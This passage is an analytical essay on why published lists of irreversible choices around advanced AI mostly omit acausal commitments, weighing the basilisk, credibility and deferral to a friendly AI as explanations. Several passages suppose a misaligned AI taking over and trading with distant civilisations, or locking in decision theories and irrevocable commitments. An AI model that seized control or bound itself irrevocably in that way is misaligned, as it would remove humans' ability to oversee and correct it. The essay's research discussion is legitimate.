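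Few lists consist only of irreversible choices. Authors have mostly listed risks, research projects or recommended actions, with some irreversible choices among them. If a list omits acausal commitments, that doesn't always mean its author considered them and decided to leave them out.

### Lists that include the subject

In 2019 Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory ten years earlier, spent a couple of hours listing the main sources of existential risk from AI and came up with 26. One was "doing acausal reasoning in a wrong way", for example by failing to make good acausal trades or by being acausally extorted. He listed building an AI with the wrong decision theory, extortion between AIs, and fixing an AI's values too early as separate risks. Dai had been posting on LessWrong since before Roko's post, so he must have known about the scandal, but he still included acausal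 extortion in a list for other AI safety researchers to read.

Kokotajlo, who had described the problem of commitment races, commented that Dai's entries mostly covered it but that it might deserve its own entry. He offered to maintain the list, and Dai arranged for him to edit it as co-author. This let him add an entry in February 2020 on the failure to solve commitment races, which he said could lead to disaster through premature commitments or "unwise hesitation in making commitments".

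*Project Ideas* (2024), a list by Lukas Finnveden published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes an entry headed "Implications of acausal decision theory". His main concern there is the risk of learning too much. If AI greatly speeds up research, our knowledge of distant civilisations could grow quickly, so he thinks it could be wise to work out beforehand what we should be happy to learn as soon as possible and what we should approach with precautions. He refers readers to Kokotajlo's post and considers updateless decision theory a step towards a solution but far from a complete one.

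Acausal reasoning also appears elsewhere in the list. Finnveden asks what dispositions we would want in a misaligned AI, one whose goals its makers did not intend, if humans lost control to it. One of these dispositions is the AI's decision theory. An AI that follows evidential decision theory might have reason to cooperate with distant civilisations when one that follows causal decision theory would not.

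Finnveden thinks it reasonably likely that a misaligned AI would leave humans a small utopia through trade with such civilisations. The AI would give up very little, because our solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources it could reach. If he is right, the decision theory that developers happen to give an AI could affect whether anyone survives its takeover.

### Lists that leave it out, or nearly

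Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) wrote for a broad scientific and political audience. In their abstract, they warn of large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but do not mention acausal reasoning. They also note that researchers disagree about how extreme risks from AI would arise, so even the better-known dangers were hard to agree on.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (March 2025), covers far more. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into about a decade, and they list the "grand challenges" this would bring, including AI takeover, coups, space settlement and the rights of digital minds. The entry closest to acausal commitments is "commitment technology". Two countries might agree to a treaty that AI systems enforce indefinitely, even if both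 come to regret it. Or one country might irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack, even if retaliating would hurt it too. An acausal commitment would need the same ability to bind oneself, but the countries in these examples can communicate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also name decision theory among the fields we know we don't fully understand, along with quantum gravity and consciousness. They warn that conceptual breakthroughs could overturn our views of the other challenges. They evidently consider decision theory important, but don't list any choice that depends on it.

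Of the five, MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) is the closest to a list of irreversible choices in the strict sense. One section covers events he thinks we should delay to keep our options open. The essay ends with a list of developments that could have lasting effects, which includes commitment technology, space settlement and AI rights but not acausal commitments.

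But MacAskill does use acausal reasoning in the essay. He warns people who care about the future against just seeking power for their own values. If you didn't know whose values would win, you would want to increase the total to be shared rather than any one person's share, and he thinks you should often act as if you didn't know. In a footnote, he says the case for this includes arguments about cooperating with "beings who may or may not be simulating us". Adopting a policy of cooperating with such beings because they may be modelling us is very close to making an acausal commitment, though MacAskill doesn't use the term or suggest making the policy binding.

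| List | Author and date | Main readers | Examples of what it covers | Acausal commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dai's sources of AI risk | Wei Dai, 2019; later additions with Daniel Kokotajlo, to 2021 | AI safety researchers | Fixing an AI's values too early; giving it the wrong decision theory | By name |
| Russell and colleagues | 2023 | Scientists and policymakers | Irreversible loss of human control | Not in the abstract |
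| Forethought, *Project Ideas* | Lukas Finnveden, 2024; updated 2025 | People looking for research projects | An AI's dispositions; what to learn about distant civilisations | By name |
| Forethought, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025 | Researchers and people interested in policy | Space settlement; digital rights; commitment technology | No entry, but related topics appear |
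| Forethought, *How to Make the Future Better* | William MacAskill, 2025 | People deciding what to work on | Choices to delay; temporary laws; AI rights | Under another name, in a footnote |

The basilisk therefore can't have kept acausal commitments off lists of irreversible choices in general, but it may have helped keep them off lists for wider audiences, or reduced them to a footnote. The two lists that mention the subject are by people who had already written about acausal reasoning, so they are poor evidence of what less specialised authors would do. All five lists also appeared more than three years after LessWrong announced the end of the ban, so they can't show what authors left out while it was in force.

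### Omitting it to protect credibility

Some authors might leave out acausal commitments because they fear that readers will think of the basilisk and stop taking them seriously. If so, we would expect them to omit the subject mainly in work for outsiders, and to discuss it with colleagues or in notes that few people read. MacAskill's footnote fits this explanation, as does the advice to save weirdness points by leaving out strange topics that the argument doesn't need.

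But MacAskill and Moorhouse included many strange topics that authors trying to sound normal would have cut. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill asks who should own distant star systems, what rules should govern contact with alien civilisations, and whether digital beings should vote when they could quickly outnumber humans. He admits that the people responsible for space governance don't seriously discuss rapid expansion into space. In their joint paper, he and Moorhouse estimate that we could reach about 10 billion galaxies, and suggest that whoever settles a star system first could probably defend it.

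MacAskill and Moorhouse also announced the paper on LessWrong, pointing out the parts likely to interest readers there and on the EA Forum. Many of those readers already knew about acausal trade, so the two would have lost little credibility with them by including an entry on it.

Embarrassment may still have played a narrower role. An author might be willing to write about galaxies but avoid the one strange topic with a famous joke attached to it. That would explain why the two 2025 lists include many speculative topics but have no entry on acausal commitments. This pattern is the best evidence the lists provide for the claim.

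MacAskill's other work and Forethought's publishing make it less likely that the aim was to keep the basilisk away from the organisation. MacAskill wrote about Newcomb's problem on LessWrong during the ban and later co-wrote "The Evidentialist's Wager", whose central argument closely resembles the case for acausal cooperation. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he also recommends Finnveden's research on the dispositions we would want in a misaligned AI, much of which concerns acausal reasoning. Forethought published Finnveden's list.

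The remark about simulators is in a footnote, but this is also weak evidence of embarrassment, because MacAskill seems to use footnotes for anything that would interrupt his argument. In Forethought's collected edition, nearby notes contain a calculation about independent probabilities and a list of further reading.

### Omitting it as a hazard

If authors left out acausal commitments because they thought the subject dangerous, the people who understood acausal threats best should have been the most reluctant to list such commitments. Authors might have mentioned the benefits of acausal trade but not extortion, perhaps noting vaguely that they had reasons not to elaborate. They would have been more willing to explain the danger privately to people they trusted.

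By contrast, the two specialists' lists mention the dangers openly. Dai names acausal extortion, and Finnveden refers readers to Kokotajlo's post, which describes how commitment races could end in disaster. Finnveden does recommend precautions about information that a civilisation might learn about others before it has decided how to respond to them, but he does not tell readers to avoid the theory. He invites them to study how serious the problem would be in practice.

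MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss threats openly. They describe how AI could make blackmail easier, and suggest that digital people might need a legal right not to be tortured, "especially as a tool for blackmail". They explain in a footnote that someone could threaten to harm a simulated copy of their victim or of the victim's loved ones. This is close to what frightens people about the basilisk, except that the threat comes from an ordinary blackmailer. They would probably have left the footnote out if they had been worried about giving anyone ideas.

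An author who left the subject out because they thought discussing it was hazardous would have a reason not to say so, so the published lists can't rule this out. But secretly leaving it out would have achieved little when the author's colleagues were openly discussing the same threats.

### Leaving it to a friendly AI

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for neglecting the subject. If any acausal trade was worth doing, he wrote, it was "exactly the sort of thing you leave up to an FAI", meaning a friendly AI. He added that such an AI would probably also act to remove anyone's motive for real blackmail. An author who agrees with him might omit acausal commitments because they would leave the decision to a wiser AI, rather than out of embarrassment or fear. We expect such authors to say so freely if asked, and to be confident that AI will solve other philosophical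 problems too.

There is a good case for his advice. A superintelligence that shared our values would presumably understand decision theory much better than we do, and a policy chosen now might commit us to a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the general version of this argument, which is that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make our other plans irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve our other problems. They accept that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand, most of which AI may soon make unnecessary. But they think we should prepare now if a problem will arise before AI can help, or if the chance to deal with it will disappear early.

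Acausal commitments could meet both conditions. A friendly AI needs some way of making choices before anyone can ask it which decision theory is best. If its developers built it to follow causal decision theory, they have already ruled out some acausal policies, perhaps without discussing them. They might not have chosen a decision theory deliberately, since training can produce one as a side effect. Finnveden cites theoretical work from 2021 on how different training algorithms affect the way an AI handles such problems.

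AI researchers might also work out what distant civilisations value, or what threats they would make, before anyone has decided whether we should know. We could then no longer choose our policy in ignorance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar reason for the United States and China to agree on sharing power before either has built superintelligence. A friendly AI that arrived after we had this knowledge would also be too late, unless it could still follow the policy its makers would have chosen in ignorance.

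Someone who wants to defer a decision has a reason to put it on a list. Deferral works only if nobody makes the decision in the meantime, and people can't guard against making it by accident if they don't know it exists. MacAskill, for example, wants to delay widespread space settlement, so he lists it and proposes that new space laws make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. A comparable rule for acausal commitments might require wide public deliberation before AIs may bind themselves irrevocably towards agents they can't contact.

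A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people today would choose the right acausal policy 30% of the time and a friendly AI would choose it 90% of the time. Let w be the chance that a developer's choice or an early discovery settles the policy before anyone consults the friendly AI, and suppose that a policy settled in this way is also right 30% of the time. Deferring the choice then leads to the right policy with probability

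0.9(1 - w) + 0.3w = 0.9 - 0.6w

If w is 50%, deferring leads to the right policy 60% of the time. Precautions that reduce w to 10% raise this to 84%. Deferring is better than deciding today in both cases, but only people who defer benefit from reducing w. Yudkowsky's advice is therefore a reason to take such precautions. The numbers are invented. Anyone who thinks that humans can't make acausal commitments, even through the AIs they build, would set w close to zero and so have little reason to list the subject.

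Acausal commitments may also need their own entry because a standard safeguard works badly for them. MacAskill recommends that important new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. His example is Intelsat, the international satellite network, whose founders began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Other countries were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary. But if a civilisation commits itself to refusing threats for only 20 years, a threatener who predicts this can time the threat for the twenty-first. A temporary ban on making acausal commitments would avoid that problem, since people could enforce it like any other law. However, it could also cause the unwise hesitation that Kokotajlo warned about.

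Deferral doesn't fully explain the omissions in the 2025 lists. MacAskill and Moorhouse include nanotechnology and technology for changing people's preferences, although they think both will probably come late and that preparing for them now has limited value. They evidently don't leave a topic out just because it can wait. Finnveden says in the introduction to his series, *Project ideas for making transformative AI go well*, that most of his projects would still be worth doing if we could be sure that AI would turn out aligned, so he apparently doesn't think that aligned AI would make preparation unnecessary.

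Deferral may still have some influence at Forethought. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes benchmarks and training data that would make AI better at strategic and philosophical reasoning. MacAskill suggests that donors pay for AI to do such research once AI is good enough, since this should be much cheaper than human work. Someone who expects these efforts to succeed soon might reasonably spend little time on a theory that has frustrated people since 2009.

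Even so, the basilisk would deserve little of the blame. Yudkowsky gave his advice in the reply that announced the ban, but he had already proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which would leave many hard moral questions to an AI. An author could reach the same conclusion about acausal trade without ever hearing of Roko.

### Omitting what readers can't act on

A simpler explanation is that lists for policymakers leave out whatever policymakers can't act on. A minister can support a treaty or fund a regulator, but nobody can yet tell her what policy to adopt towards civilisations we will never meet, because theorists don't agree on how to respond to threats or even on which decision theory is correct. If this explanation is right, authors who write for governments will omit acausal commitments whatever they think of the basilisk. They will also omit other unsolved theoretical problems,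 and they won't give a different reason in private.

The differences between the lists mostly fit their audiences and authorship. Dai and Finnveden wrote for researchers, who can work on unsolved problems. Russell and colleagues wrote for a much broader audience and needed wording that many co-authors would sign. A proposal about acausal commitments would have been hard to agree on even if Roko had never posted.

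The two 2025 lists fit less well, because they cover topics that most policymakers don't take seriously. But MacAskill can usually suggest a practical next step. For space he proposes a treaty clause, and for digital minds he suggests that AI companies hire people to work on AI welfare. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* includes an organisation to broker deals with potentially misaligned AIs, and someone could start setting it up now. For acausal commitments, the obvious next step is more theoretical work.

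That would still be a reason to put them in a research agenda. MacAskill ends his essay with one, in which he asks how people with different values might trade with one another, but not how to deal with agents we can't contact. He also says that applied research currently seems more valuable to him than theoretical research, because it is more likely to affect decisions. An author with that preference could take the theory seriously and still leave out acausal commitments.

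Simple oversight and differences of interest probably matter too. MacAskill writes that he has almost certainly missed crucial areas of research, and Finnveden calls his own lists "definitely not exhaustive". Dai, Kokotajlo and Finnveden all listed problems they had worked on themselves. If most authors do this, a subject with very few specialists will be missing from most lists. The basilisk could then affect the lists indirectly by keeping the number of specialists low, but only if it discouraged people from studying acausal commitments.

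Future lists could help show whether authors omit acausal commitments because nobody can act on them or because the basilisk is embarrassing. MacAskill and Moorhouse already want people to work out in advance how AIs should behave in unusual, high-stakes situations. If a company had to decide whether to let its AI commit to refusing all threats, including threats from agents it can only reason about, policymakers and developers would have a concrete choice to make. If authors then listed other rules for AI behaviour but left this one out, the first explanation would be much harder to defend.
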